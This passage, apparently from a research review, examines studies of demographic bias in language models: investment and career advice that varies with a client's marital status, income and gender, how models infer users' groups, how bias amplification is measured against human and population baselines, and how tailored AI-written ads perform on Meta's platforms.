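All the profiles described married people, so the test provides no evidence on the effect of marital status. It also left out African American women, so it can't show whether race and gender together have a different effect from either alone.

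### Marital status, age and income

Earlier work on marital status measured associations between words instead of advice. Arzaghi, Carichon and Farnadi (2024), in *Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models*, tested BERT and GPT-2, which date from 2018 and 2019, and versions of Llama 2 and Falcon with 7 billion parameters from 2023. They wrote sentences such as "In the property market, these people are often seen as ___", replaced "these people" with a group, and calculated how likely each model was to fill the blank with one of nine words for poor or nine words for rich. Their poverty score is

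P(poor words) ÷ (P(poor words) + P(rich words)).

A score of 0.5 means the model assigns both the same probability, and a higher score means it assigns poverty the higher probability. Combining 843 sentence templates with many names for each group produced almost a million sentences.

| Model | Neutral terms | Female terms | Male terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 0.596 | 0.677 | 0.527 |
| Llama 2 | 0.602 | 0.672 | 0.528 |
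| GPT-2 | 0.598 | 0.584 | 0.550 |
| BERT | 0.457 | 0.462 | 0.464 |

Married people had the lowest poverty scores in Falcon, Llama 2 and GPT-2, and separated and divorced people had the highest. BERT scored every marital status about the same. Combinations of demographic traits gave the most extreme scores. Llama 2 scored "divorced Indigenous mother" at 0.885, while Falcon scored "white man" at 0.208.

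BERT's even scores are weak evidence of fairness. Arzaghi and colleagues also checked how often each model ranked a relevant word above an irrelevant one such as "apple", and BERT did so less often than the others. A model that is poor at fitting words to a sentence may also fail to pick up the stereotype, which would make its scores look even.

The wording of the sentences is a larger problem. "Often seen as" describes how other people view a group, so a model could accurately complete the sentence with a stereotype because the stereotype is common. The scores therefore can't show how a model would advise a divorced woman, and BERT wasn't built to write advice. They are even weaker evidence about current models, which have had much more training in answering users' questions.

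Agliata and Hasso (2026), in *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, tested recommendations from GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026. They invented 1,000 clients, each with $200,000 to invest, and asked the models to choose a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in shares for each. Each description gave the client's age, income, job type, goal, time horizon and tolerance for risk, and whether the client was single without dependents, married with dependents or divorced with dependents. A name and pronouns indicated gender, and the name also suggested ethnicity. They submitted each client to each model five times, and each model chose the same portfolio every time for 83% to 92% of clients.

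Risk tolerance and time horizon had by far the largest effects, as they should, but the other details also mattered. Agliata and Hasso used a statistical model of the answers to estimate how likely the 90% portfolio was to be recommended to a single 45-year-old white man who earns $300,000, has moderate risk tolerance and is investing for retirement in 30 years. They then changed one detail at a time.

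| Client | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single man of 45, no dependents | 4% | 37% | 17% |
| A woman instead | 4% | 42% | 23% |
| Aged 28 instead | 9% | 55% | 26% |
| Aged 62 instead | 2% | 35% | 5% |
| Married with dependents instead | 2% | 20% | 10% |
| Divorced with dependents instead | 1% | 19% | 11% |

They picked this client because the models were close to recommending a different portfolio, which makes the effects of changing other details easier to see. For a client with a conservative attitude to risk, changing those details would usually not change the recommendation.

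All three models were significantly more cautious with married and divorced clients than with single ones. However, every married or divorced client had dependents and no single client did, so dependents may explain all of the extra caution. The fairest comparison is therefore between married and divorced clients. GPT 5.5 and Gemini were slightly more cautious with the divorced client and Claude was slightly less cautious, so divorce did not consistently make the models more cautious. The study can't show whether marriage alone has an effect.

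Income had a larger effect. The odds of recommending a riskier portfolio were ten times as high for a client earning $300,000 as for one earning $50,000 in GPT 5.5, about five times as high in Gemini and nearly three times as high in Claude. Agliata and Hasso count income as a legitimate consideration, and there is a good argument for that, because a high earner can replace losses more easily. But safer advice lowers the client's expected return, which the prompt gave as 7% for the 60% portfolio and 9% for the 90% one. Over 30 years, $200,000 grows to about $1.5 million at 7% and $2.7 million at 9%, though the 90% portfolio carries a greater risk of heavy losses. A client earning $50,000 who says they accept that risk may reasonably ask why they should get safer advice because of their salary.

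Gender had a significant effect only in Claude, which gave women the riskier portfolios. In the experiment by Choukhmane and colleagues, GPT-5.2 gave women the safer ones. The prompts differed as well as the models. Agliata and Hasso stated every client's risk tolerance, but many users leave it out, and a model may then use gender to guess it. Agliata and Hasso suggest testing this by removing one financial fact at a time and checking whether the personal details gain influence.

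### Career advice for high-status and low-status names

A recommendation can also be less useful without containing a lower number. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) propose *situated interaction auditing*, a method that sends a model the same request from users with different apparent backgrounds and compares the answers on several measures. They tried it in Spanish with prompts that began "My name is" and then asked for practical advice in one of nine areas, such as employment. They created 118 invented users with Chilean names, varying gender and also combining first names and surnames that Chileans associate with high or low socioeconomic status.

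The researchers tested GPT-4o mini, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-3.6-27B. A program counted hedging words and *boosters* (words that express confidence). Two model judges rated each answer from 1 to 5. One rated how technical the language was, and the other rated helpfulness, meaning whether the answer gave complete and concrete steps.

Across all nine areas, the differences were small and mostly insignificant. The largest were in GPT-4o mini's employment advice, where users with high-status names got more positive (d = 0.48) and more helpful (d = 0.26) answers. Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.26 means that a randomly chosen answer to a high-status user is more helpful than one to a low-status user about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

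Low-status users got more hedges and more boosters, which Abeliuk and colleagues interpret as patronising. Word counts are weak evidence for that, since hedges and boosters have opposite meanings. The difference in helpfulness would be a clearer harm if it were real, but the helpfulness judge agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of 0.42, against 0.56 for technicality), and four of the five raters had co-written the paper.

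The results also did not hold for the other models. Qwen-2.5's answers were more positive towards low-status users, and Qwen-3.6, the newest of the three models, showed no significant difference in hedges, boosters or tone. Abeliuk and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons across areas, models and measures, so some of the differences in employment advice may be due to chance. The study gives stronger evidence that a name can change an answer than that low-status users generally get worse answers. Names are also an imprecise proxy for income because, in Chile as elsewhere, they suggest ethnicity as well as class.

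### Users who never state their group

A chatbot may infer things about a user who gives neither a name nor a demographic label. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) simulated 14,000 conversations with three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The simulated user asked for six pieces of advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some conversations used neutral topics, such as bread, and others used topics stereotypically associated with an age, gender, race or socioeconomic group, such as beer for men.

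The researchers then used a *linear probe* to look for the user's group in the models' internal calculations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a category from the numbers inside a model partway through its work. They trained the probe on introductions in which users either stated their group or gave no such information. After conversations about stereotypically Asian interests, the probe classified Gemma's user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Stereotypes of women, men and teenagers also had significant effects in both models.

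Users would find this hard to discover by asking directly. When a user asked "What is my gender?" or "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of conversations. Indirect requests revealed more. For example, after stereotypically Asian topics, Llama answered a request for a story about a festival "from my culture" with one that featured Korean street food and K-pop.

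Stating an identity at the start that didn't match the stereotype reduced the stereotype's effect but didn't always remove it. In such conversations, for example when a man says he is a man and then asks about designing clothes, the probe assigned Llama's user the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma was affected for most groups, and its answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often, depending on the combination. For users who called themselves non-binary, the probe found the stereotyped gender in Gemma more often than the stated one.

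Neplenbroek and colleagues could largely correct this by changing the model's internal numbers while it wrote:

new numbers = old numbers + N × (the probe's weights for the stated group).

With a suitable N, the models rated the stated group as most likely in more than 77% of conversations. For many groups, they did so in every conversation. If N was too large, the answer became just the name of the group. The method worked poorly for users who had not stated their group. When the researchers pushed the models towards "no information", answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

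These conversations were built to contain one stereotype after another, which real ones rarely do. Abeliuk and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up by Neplenbroek and others, in which models struggled to infer users' groups from realistic conversation histories. A probe shows only that the model contains information about a user's group, which may or may not affect a later answer about money. A useful test would be to run a conversation full of such hints and then ask the model for a salary figure. The effect of earlier hints matters more for chatbots that remember past conversations, because a detail a user mentioned months ago could affect today's advice.

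### When different advice is better advice

Some of these differences would be correct if they followed from facts about the user. American women live about five years longer than men on average, so a single woman of 67 may have good reason to withdraw a little less from her savings each year than a single man of the same age. In Chile, women can draw a pension at 60 and men at 65. Married Americans who file taxes jointly have different tax brackets from single people, and a divorced American whose marriage lasted at least ten years may be able to claim Social Security benefits based on a former spouse's earnings. A chatbot that gave married and divorced users identical retirement advice would get a perfect score on a test for equal treatment, but it could cost the divorced user thousands of dollars if it left out those benefits.

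A fact about a group justifies different advice only if it supports that particular difference. Women's longer life expectancy is a poor reason for GPT-5.2 to recommend fewer shares to them, because savings that must last longer usually need more growth. Lower risk tolerance would be a better reason, and surveys do find it among women on average, but the model's reply could include a question about the user's own tolerance. In the retirement scenario from the seven-chatbot test, even life expectancy is irrelevant if the spouses are a man and a woman of similar age, because their savings have to support the same two people whichever of them is typing.

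The experiments mostly prevent the model from asking the user questions. Sorokovikova and colleagues allowed only a dollar figure, and Agliata and Hasso required one of three portfolios and told the models not to suggest other advice. These limits make answers easy to compare, but they force the model to guess where a good adviser would want to know more. In a longer conversation, the model might give a woman the same advice as a man once she said she was comfortable with risk, but she would first have to suspect that it had assumed otherwise.

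## Comparing model output with human writing and population facts

An experiment that changes only the group label can show that a model treats two groups differently, but not that it treats them more differently than people do. In the experiment by Choukhmane and colleagues, adding "I am a woman" lowered the recommended share of risky assets by about half a percentage point. The gap between women's and men's real portfolios may be larger or smaller than that. To claim that a model amplifies a stereotype, researchers need a reference from outside the experiment, such as data on real portfolios.

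### Amplification as a difference between two gaps

The claim can be written as a formula:

amplification = (group gap in the model's output) − (group gap in the reference).

Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men prefer product A to product B, a gap of 10 percentage points. A model recommends A to 95% of women and 5% of men, a gap of 90 points. The amplification is 90 − 10 = 80 points. A result of zero would mean that the model reproduces the real gap. A negative result usually means that the model narrows the gap, but it can also mean that the model reverses it. For example, recommending A to 5% of women and 95% of men would give −90 − 10 = −100 points, which does not indicate a milder stereotype.

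Some researchers divide one gap by the other instead, which here gives 90 ÷ 10 = 9. Ratios can mislead when the real gap is small. If the real gap is one point and the model's is five, the ratio is 5, but the gaps differ by only four points.

A model can recommend A to 95% of women and 5% of men without any hostility to either group. If it has only the customer's gender to go on and must name one product, A is the better guess for every woman and B for every man. The lopsided recommendations suit 54.5% of customers, while recommendations that copied the real 55–45 split would suit only 50.5%. A system that developers reward for correct guesses could learn to amplify the real difference. Such a system mostly fails people who differ from most of their group. For example, 45% of women prefer B, and the model recommends A to 95% of them.

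*Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025), which deals with political groups, uses a formula from Bordalo and colleagues for this kind of exaggeration:

estimate for women = women's real figure + γ × (women's real figure − men's real figure).

In the example, γ is 4, since 55 + 4 × 10 = 95. Any γ above zero describes a stereotype with a "kernel of truth", because it exaggerates a real difference. If the two real figures are equal, no value of γ produces a gap, so any gap in a model's output has no basis in those figures.

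### Human writers given the same prompt

*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) compared self-portraits written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with those of people who had answered the same request. The prompts included "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The models wrote 2,700 short portraits, covering every combination of three genders and five races or ethnicities.

To find the words that distinguished each group's portraits, they treated men and White people as *unmarked*, the groups English speakers tend to take as the default. They compared each word's odds of appearing in a group's portraits and in the unmarked group's, using the rest of the portraits to stabilize the estimates for rare words. They kept a word if the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. A word counted as typical of Black women only if it distinguished their portraits from both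 White people's and men's.

This method can find words that researchers didn't think to list in advance. In GPT-4's portraits, the words for women included "beautiful", "delicate" and "petite", and those for men included "muscular", "jawline" and "jeans". These results make the slogan "Savings made beautiful" seem slightly less likely to be a fluke, although appearance is a natural topic for a self-portrait and not for a savings slogan.

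In GPT-3.5's portraits, "independent" was typical only of women. Cheng and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to counter stereotypes might cause this pattern. Mentioning independence only for women implies that it is unusual in a woman, and "empowering women" could have a similar implication.

The human texts came from an earlier study, in which Black and White Americans described themselves and imagined themselves as members of the other race. Cheng and colleagues counted words from two published lists of stereotypes, one about Black people and one about White people. These words made up a larger share of the models' portraits than of the human ones.

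The human texts varied only race, so they can't show whether GPT-4 wrote "beautiful" for women more often than people would. A model can also use a larger share of stereotype words than people do without showing a wider gap between groups. GPT-3.5, for example, used words from the Black list, such as "tall" and "athletic", more often for White people than for Black people. The human writers used a wider range of the listed words, while the models never used the hostile ones, such as "lazy" and "criminal", so a count that weights "athletic" and "criminal" equally makes the models look worse than many readers would judge them.

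Two later studies suggest that the problem has continued, though neither establishes how large it is. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) applied the marked-words method to later models. The self-descriptions these models wrote for non-binary people had more marked words and less variety of meaning, while those for men were among the most varied. *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) compared ten AI-generated personas (fictional users that guide designers' work) with ten written by experts in human–computer interaction. Readers found the AI-generated ones clearer and more informative but also more stereotypical. The sample was small, and the experts had little experience writing personas. No study seems to have given current models and professional copywriters the same advertising brief.

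### Surveys of who does what, and of personality

Surveys can provide a reference when there are no human-written texts to compare against. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, recruited 695 adults in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Respondents rated 12 occupations and 10 household tasks from −2 (almost always done by men) to +2 (almost always done by women). The researchers then asked eight models, including GPT-5.1, the same survey question. They also asked the models, without mentioning gender, for a film, podcast or other piece of media about a person in the role, and used another model to identify the main character's gender.

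The direct answers followed the survey closely, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the five general-purpose models, but the generated media did not. Switching from questions to media moved the scores 0.72 points towards men. Men's average share rose from 44% to 66%, and their share among cooks rose from 16% to 79%.

The media were more male than the survey for 19 of the 22 roles, including roles that respondents associated with women. A story usually needs one main character, but that can't explain this result, because a model that always chose the more common gender would make roles associated with women more female and roles associated with men more male, as in the example with two products.

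The shift also depended on the language of the prompt. For India, Kenya and Nigeria, an audit in English alone would have missed most of it, because the shift in English was small and not significant. It was four to six times as large in Hindi and Yoruba, about twice as large in Swahili, and absent in Hausa.

Only 30 of the respondents were American, but their ratings of the occupations correlated at 0.95 with US labour statistics. A more important limit is that the survey used a five-point scale, while the media were scored only as male, female or unclear. When Kazemi and colleagues put both on the same scale, about three quarters of the shift remained. Their prompts also named no audience, so the results apply mainly to generic messages, which may already be about a man.

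Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, told each of six models that it had hired "Candidate A", gave only the candidate's sex, and had it rate the candidate on the 100 statements of a standard personality questionnaire. They repeated this 400 times for each sex in four languages. The table covers emotionality, which includes fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. It gives the gap between women and men as d, the measure that Abeliuk and colleagues used. The human figures come from people who rated themselves on the same questionnaire.

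| Emotionality gap (d) | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the US, South Korea, Japan and Hong Kong | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

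Claude's gap in Korean is five times the gap in Korea, while DeepSeek's gap in Chinese is about a sixth of the gap in Hong Kong. Gemini's gap is almost the same in English and Chinese, but it is smaller than the American gap and larger than the Hong Kong one.

These multiples are less reliable than they look, because d divides a gap by the typical spread of the scores. For humans, that spread is how much people differ from one another, but for the model it is how much its ratings vary when it judges the same imaginary candidate repeatedly, which can be very little. If women score 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale, d is 0.4 when the spread is 0.5 points and 2 when it is 0.1. Claude's gap in Korean could therefore be five times the human gap in d but no larger in points. Choi and colleagues report that other effect-size formulas preserve the overall pattern, but the gap in points would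 be easier to interpret.

They also acknowledge that rating a stranger is different from rating oneself. A person who knew only that Candidate A was a woman would have little to go on except stereotypes, and might exaggerate too. It would be fairer to compare the models with people doing the same task.

### Younger women in generated résumés

Official statistics on age provide a reference that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, *Nature*, 2025) reports on 34,560 résumés that GPT-4o mini wrote for 54 occupations. The researchers used women's and men's names that were similar in popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. The résumés under women's names described people who were 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less experience.

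The US census shows no systematic age difference between working women and men, so compared with the census, nearly all of the 1.6-year difference is amplification. The comparison is imperfect because census figures for age and gender together were not available for each occupation, and people who write résumés are not representative of all workers.

The experiment also included 2,700 résumés with no name, a baseline that most of the paired-prompt studies lack. The model made women younger and men older than the candidates in these résumés, so at least in this task, it adjusted for both genders rather than treating men as the default.

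Guilbeault and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini score the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women, although young women scored higher than young men. The effect was small, with ten extra years adding about 0.4 points on average. The experience missing from the women's résumés is probably the more important finding. Real applicants would enter their own dates, but a model that writes sample résumés or fills gaps in a draft could make a woman look more junior than she is.

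### People who differ from their group

A model can get the gap between two groups right and still be wrong about most of their members. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the profiles of 1,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey, an international poll. The profiles included age, education, occupation and socioeconomic status. Each model then answered 55 of the survey's questions on each person's behalf.

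Their *homogenization rate* is the share of people for whom

distance(model's answers, group's typical answers) < distance(person's real answers, group's typical answers).

The group's typical answer to each question is the median. Suppose the typical answers to two questions are 5 and 5, and one member answered 2 and 9. That person's distance from the group is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the model answers 4 and 6 for this person, its distance is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4. The person counts towards the rate because the model makes them look more typical of the group than they are.

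The human baseline is 50%, because another member of the group answering in the model's place would be closer to the typical answers about half the time. GPT-5.1 scored 80.8% and Qwen2.5-72B scored 83.2%. Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times to test whether chance could explain such rates, and for five of the models it could not.

However, a high rate doesn't prove prejudice. A statistician who knew only the profile would do well to give the group's typical answers every time, and would score close to 100%. The measure mostly shows how little a profile reveals about a person. Giving GPT-5.1 the profile raised the average correlation between its answers and people's real ones only from 0.584 to 0.613. A company that calls such answers personalised is promising more than the profile can deliver. Five of the seven models also exaggerated the survey's differences between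 groups, which is amplification as the formula defines it, measured as a ratio.

Zhong and colleagues then replaced the profile with a conversation about careers or investments. The homogenization rate fell for every model, including to 32.4% for GPT-5.1. In the career conversations, GPT-5.1's rate was still above 80% after three exchanges but dropped to 24% after five.

These conversations are poor evidence of a remedy, because GPT-5 wrote the user's side from the profile, without access to the real person's opinions, and so invented any individual details. GPT-5.1's answers became less typical of the group but no closer to the person's own. Their correlation with the real answers was 0.539 after the career conversations and 0.574 after the investment ones, both lower than with no information.

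In a check on 80 real conversations, three of the four models tested gave answers further from the group's typical ones when they had a user's chat history instead of a profile. This supports the idea that conversation history weakens the influence of a group label. But the check measured only distance from the group's typical answers, so it doesn't show whether the new answers suited the user better.

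Marketers also ask models to play survey respondents to decide which group to target. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, against two large surveys. It measured how much of the variation in answers group membership explains, then subtracted the figure for people from the figure for the model. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but explained up to 67% in the models' answers. The models' gaps between groups were two to four times as large as the real ones, and a marketer who relied on them would have picked the wrong group at least half the time.

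The 67% is far too large to be due to chance, but the typical results are less certain. Chen and colleagues calculated the human figures from the full surveys but the models' figures from only about 100 respondents per question. If 100 people are split into seven groups at random, group membership will appear to explain about 6% of the variation. The median excess on the American survey was between 3% and 10%, depending on the model and prompt. Chance can also produce large gaps between the highest and lowest groups when the groups are small, so some of the wrong targets may be due to the small sample.

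If models exaggerated only because they had to name a single answer, asking them for probabilities instead should remove the excess. Doing so reduced the excess from 13.6% to 5.4% for Llama 3.3 70B on the international survey, but hardly changed it for Sonnet 4.6. Having to give a single answer therefore explains part of the exaggeration for some models, but not all of it.

### Mismatched prompts and captions

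Part of an apparent amplification can come from comparing texts that had different instructions. The clearest demonstration concerns pictures. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose training data are public. They generated images of people in 62 occupations and compared them with training images whose captions named the same occupations. For each occupation, they calculated

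amplification = |% women in generated images − 50| − |% women in training images − 50|.

If an occupation is 25% female in the training images and 10% female in the generated ones, its distance from an even split grows from 25 to 40 points, an increase of 15. The analysis excludes occupations where the majority gender switched, because the formula doesn't distinguish a female majority from a male one.

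The average was 12.57 points at first. But the prompts were bare requests, such as a photo of an engineer's face, while many captions described the person in detail. People who write captions also tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. The training images therefore included many women whom someone had explicitly labelled as women, and the prompts asked for nothing of the kind. The amplification shrank as Seshadri and colleagues made the captions and prompts more alike:

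| Training images used for comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't state gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Original captions reused as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure slightly understates the amplification, because many of the reused captions state the person's gender and the model follows them. Among captions that don't state it, the figure was 2.05, so most of the apparent amplification still disappears.

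Small changes in the prompt could also reverse a result. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. This is a reason to doubt that added context always amplifies stereotypes, as Islam suggests it does for text.

It would be easy to make the same mistake by comparing ChatGPT's savings slogans with a real bank's advertisement for women, which comes from a much fuller brief. A fair comparison would give the copywriter and the model identical instructions, as in Marked Personas.

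### The choice of reference

People tend to exaggerate group differences, which makes it harder to choose between human writing and population facts as a baseline. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) asked some people what they saw in abstract art and inkblots, and asked others to predict what women or men would see. They gave both tasks to two older models, GPT-4o mini and a version of Llama 3.2. They then used a classifier to predict from the words alone which gender each answer belonged to, with chance accuracy at 50%.

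When GPT-4o mini was the classifier, it was right for 53.8% of people's own answers, so women and men saw much the same things. It was right for 74.8% of people's predictions and 84.9% of GPT-4o mini's predictions. The model's score is therefore 31 points above the score for what women and men actually see, and 10 points above the score for what people think they see. With Llama as the classifier, these gaps are 22 and 7 points. A copywriter guessing what will appeal to women is making this kind of prediction, so the smaller gap is the better guide to whether a model is worse than the person it replaces.

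In other studies, a different reference would remove the amplification altogether.

| Measure | Model | One reference | Another reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years by which women are younger (Guilbeault and colleagues) | 1.6 in résumés | About 0 in the US workforce | 6.5 among celebrities on the film site IMDb |
| Emotionality gap, GPT-5.2 in Korean (Choi and colleagues) | 0.93 | 0.41 among South Koreans | 0.98 among Americans |
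| Men's share of roles (Kazemi and colleagues) | 66% in generated media | 44% in the models' direct answers | About 75% in film and television |

In every row, the model's figure is higher than the first reference and lower than the second. Some of the second references are poor matches, since celebrities are not typical job applicants and film characters don't have the same 22 roles. Still, a critic and a defender of the model could each cite accurate numbers by choosing different columns.

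The right comparison depends on the question. Comparing a model's output with human writing shows whether an advertiser who replaces a copywriter with a model will publish more stereotypes. This sets a low standard, because copywriters use stereotypes too, and a model could match them and still write "man-style". One model may also be worse than many copywriters with equally strong stereotypes, because the copywriters would probably produce a wider range of clichés. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, people's answers were more varied than the models' in every condition.

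Comparing a text with population facts can show whether it misdescribes a group, but those facts reflect existing inequalities. If women in some job earn 10% less than men, a chatbot that tells women to ask for 10% less has an amplification of zero and still costs them money. The comparison cannot show whether a real difference between groups justifies treating them differently.

Kazemi and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to correct the male shift. When told to represent genders in a balanced way, seven of the eight models overshot towards women. GPT-5.1's correlation with the survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22. Telling the models to match each country's real demographics avoided the overshoot but did not reliably improve the results. The researchers point out that a model that matches the survey reproduces patterns the respondents may want to change, while a balanced one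 imposes its developers' values.

None of these comparisons provides a baseline for marital status, and income appears only indirectly, as socioeconomic status in Zhong and colleagues' profiles. A model may well exaggerate how much divorced people think about starting again, but nobody can calculate by how much until someone surveys divorced people or has copywriters write messages for them.

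## How audiences and advertising platforms respond to targeted text

Advertisers can defend stereotyped copy by saying that it works. If "Savings made beautiful" persuades more women to open an account than a plain slogan does, a bank has a reason to use it. Most studies of generated text can't test this defence because no audience reads the text. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) instead ran generated text as real advertisements on Meta's platforms. They varied gender and age, but not marital status or income.

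### Tailored ads for a hiking article

El Fraihi and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small version of Llama 3.1 write ads for 20 *Guardian* articles about cities, travel and culture. The audiences were women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people aged 55 and over. In a first round, some of the ads addressed the audience directly and others showed no sign of tailoring, and more detailed prompts hardly helped. The researchers therefore sorted what the models had done into three strategies and asked for each one explicitly:

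- *Tone*: the ad names the audience or imitates how it supposedly talks.
- *Added themes*: the ad brings in ideas associated with the audience that are not in the article.
- *Selective emphasis*: the ad picks out details of the article that might appeal to the audience.

Each model wrote 12 tailored ads and one generic ad for each article, 780 in total. GPT-4o scored them all, and the researchers ran the best-scoring ads for only one article, about a mountain trail in Corsica.

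These ads test tailoring better than they test stereotyping. The tone ad for women opens with "Women, escape the everyday!", followed by a call to conquer "Europe's toughest trek", which if anything goes against a stereotype. The tone ad for older people opens with "Fellow adventurers (55+)".

### Engagement and stated preferences

In the live test, each audience in the United Kingdom got five versions of the ad: a picture without text, the generic ad and the three tailored ones. Each version ran for three days at €20 a day and reached between 482 and 816 people. Engagement is the share of people reached who interacted with the ad, for example by liking or sharing it. In a separate survey, 200 people from each group saw the four versions with text and chose the one that appealed to them most. The table gives live engagement, then the survey share, both in percent.

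| Version | Women | Men | Aged 18–24 | Aged 55+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 26 / – | 21 / – | 24 / – | 13 / – |
| Generic | 21 / 41.8 | 22 / 41.8 | 20 / 36.6 | 19 / 14.5 |
| Tone | 27 / 13.4 | 20 / 8.5 | 26 / 20.3 | 14 / 22.5 |
| Added themes | 26 / 16.4 | 24 / 16.9 | 22 / 20.3 | 20 / 28.5 |
| Selective emphasis | 25 / 20.9 | 21 / 23.4 | 21 / 16.3 | 19 / 17.5 |

El Fraihi and colleagues conclude that tailoring did not consistently improve engagement. Averaged over the four audiences, the generic ad engaged 20.5% of people and the tailored ads between 21.5% and 23%. The ad with a tailored tone differed most from the generic ad, with engagement 6 points higher among women and young adults and 5 points lower among older people. Each of these differences would narrowly pass a standard significance test by itself, but none would remain significant after correcting for the 12 comparisons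 between a tailored ad and the generic one.

The published analysis doesn't make those comparisons, because it compares the ads with the picture without text. It finds that a tailored tone significantly lowered engagement among older people. But it pools all four tests, so the older people it covers probably include some who saw ads written for women or men. In the test aimed at older people, the ad with a tailored tone did worse than the generic ad but about as well as the picture alone.

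The finding of "no consistent improvement" also does not rule out a small improvement. With about 600 people per version, the test would usually miss a difference smaller than six or seven percentage points. The 6.7% gain that Jiang and colleagues measured at Meta would be only 1.4 points on a base of 21%. That gain is worth money to an advertiser but would be too small for this test to detect reliably.

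Meta's split tests are not true random assignment either. The tool divides an audience into groups, one for each ad, but within each group Meta's delivery system still shows the ad to the people it predicts will engage. If it showed the women's tone ad mostly to keen hikers and the generic ad to a broader mix, the tone ad would get more engagement even if no woman preferred it. El Fraihi and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the results as effects of the wording alone.

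The tailored ads usually cost less per interaction. Among young adults, for example, the tone ad cost €0.10 and the generic ad €0.13. El Fraihi and colleagues take this to mean that the platform favours tailored text even when people don't respond to it more. But in every group, the ad that Meta rated most likely to be cheapest also had the highest engagement, so the costs may reflect differences in response too small for the engagement test to confirm.

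In the survey, women, men and young adults chose the generic ad more often than any other single ad, but in all three groups the tailored ads together got more votes. Women and men were least likely to choose the tone ad, which opens by naming their gender. When the ads ran live, however, the tone ad had the highest engagement among women. Women may dislike being addressed as women but click anyway, or Meta's system may have shown the ad to women who don't mind.

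Older people's answers differed from everyone else's. Their favourite was the ad with added themes, which never mentions age. But 37.5% said "Fellow adventurers (55+)" would appeal most to people like them, while 22.5% chose it for themselves. They may believe the stereotype about other people their age but not about themselves. A marketer who asks a focus group what "people like you" want could therefore get a stereotype that few of the participants would respond to.

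### How wording alone can steer an ad

Meta sells each advertising space in an automatic auction. Its system considers the advertiser's bid, the predicted chance that this particular user will engage, and the quality of the ad. Leaving quality aside, the calculation is roughly

score = bid × predicted chance that this person engages.

Suppose an advertiser bids €1 per interaction, and the best rival ad scores 2.2 cents for both a woman and a man. If the system predicts a 2.5% chance of engagement for each of them, the ad scores 2.5 cents (the bid times the predicted chance) and both see it. Now the advertiser rewrites the text, and the predictions become 3% for the woman and 2% for the man. The woman still sees the ad, but the man doesn't, because 2 cents is less than 2.2. Since an auction has only one winner, a small change in the prediction was enough to stop the man from seeing the ad,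 even if the advertiser never intended to exclude men.

El Fraihi and colleagues tested whether generated text can have this effect. They ran each of the 12 tailored texts in 30 identical sets of ads, with the same picture and link, for 12 hours. They set no targeting, so anyone in the United Kingdom could see the ads. The table gives the median share of the people reached who belonged to the group in the column heading. An asterisk marks a share that the researchers found significantly different from the share for the picture without text.

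| Version | Men, text for women | Men, text for men | Aged 18–24, text for young adults | Aged 55+, text for older people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 62.7% | 62.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| Tone | 54.4%* | 64.2%* | 41.1% | 8.1%* |
| Added themes | 58.9%* | 62.4% | 45.7% | 7.9%* |
| Selective emphasis | 58.7%* | 61.9% | 49.1%* | 14.7% |

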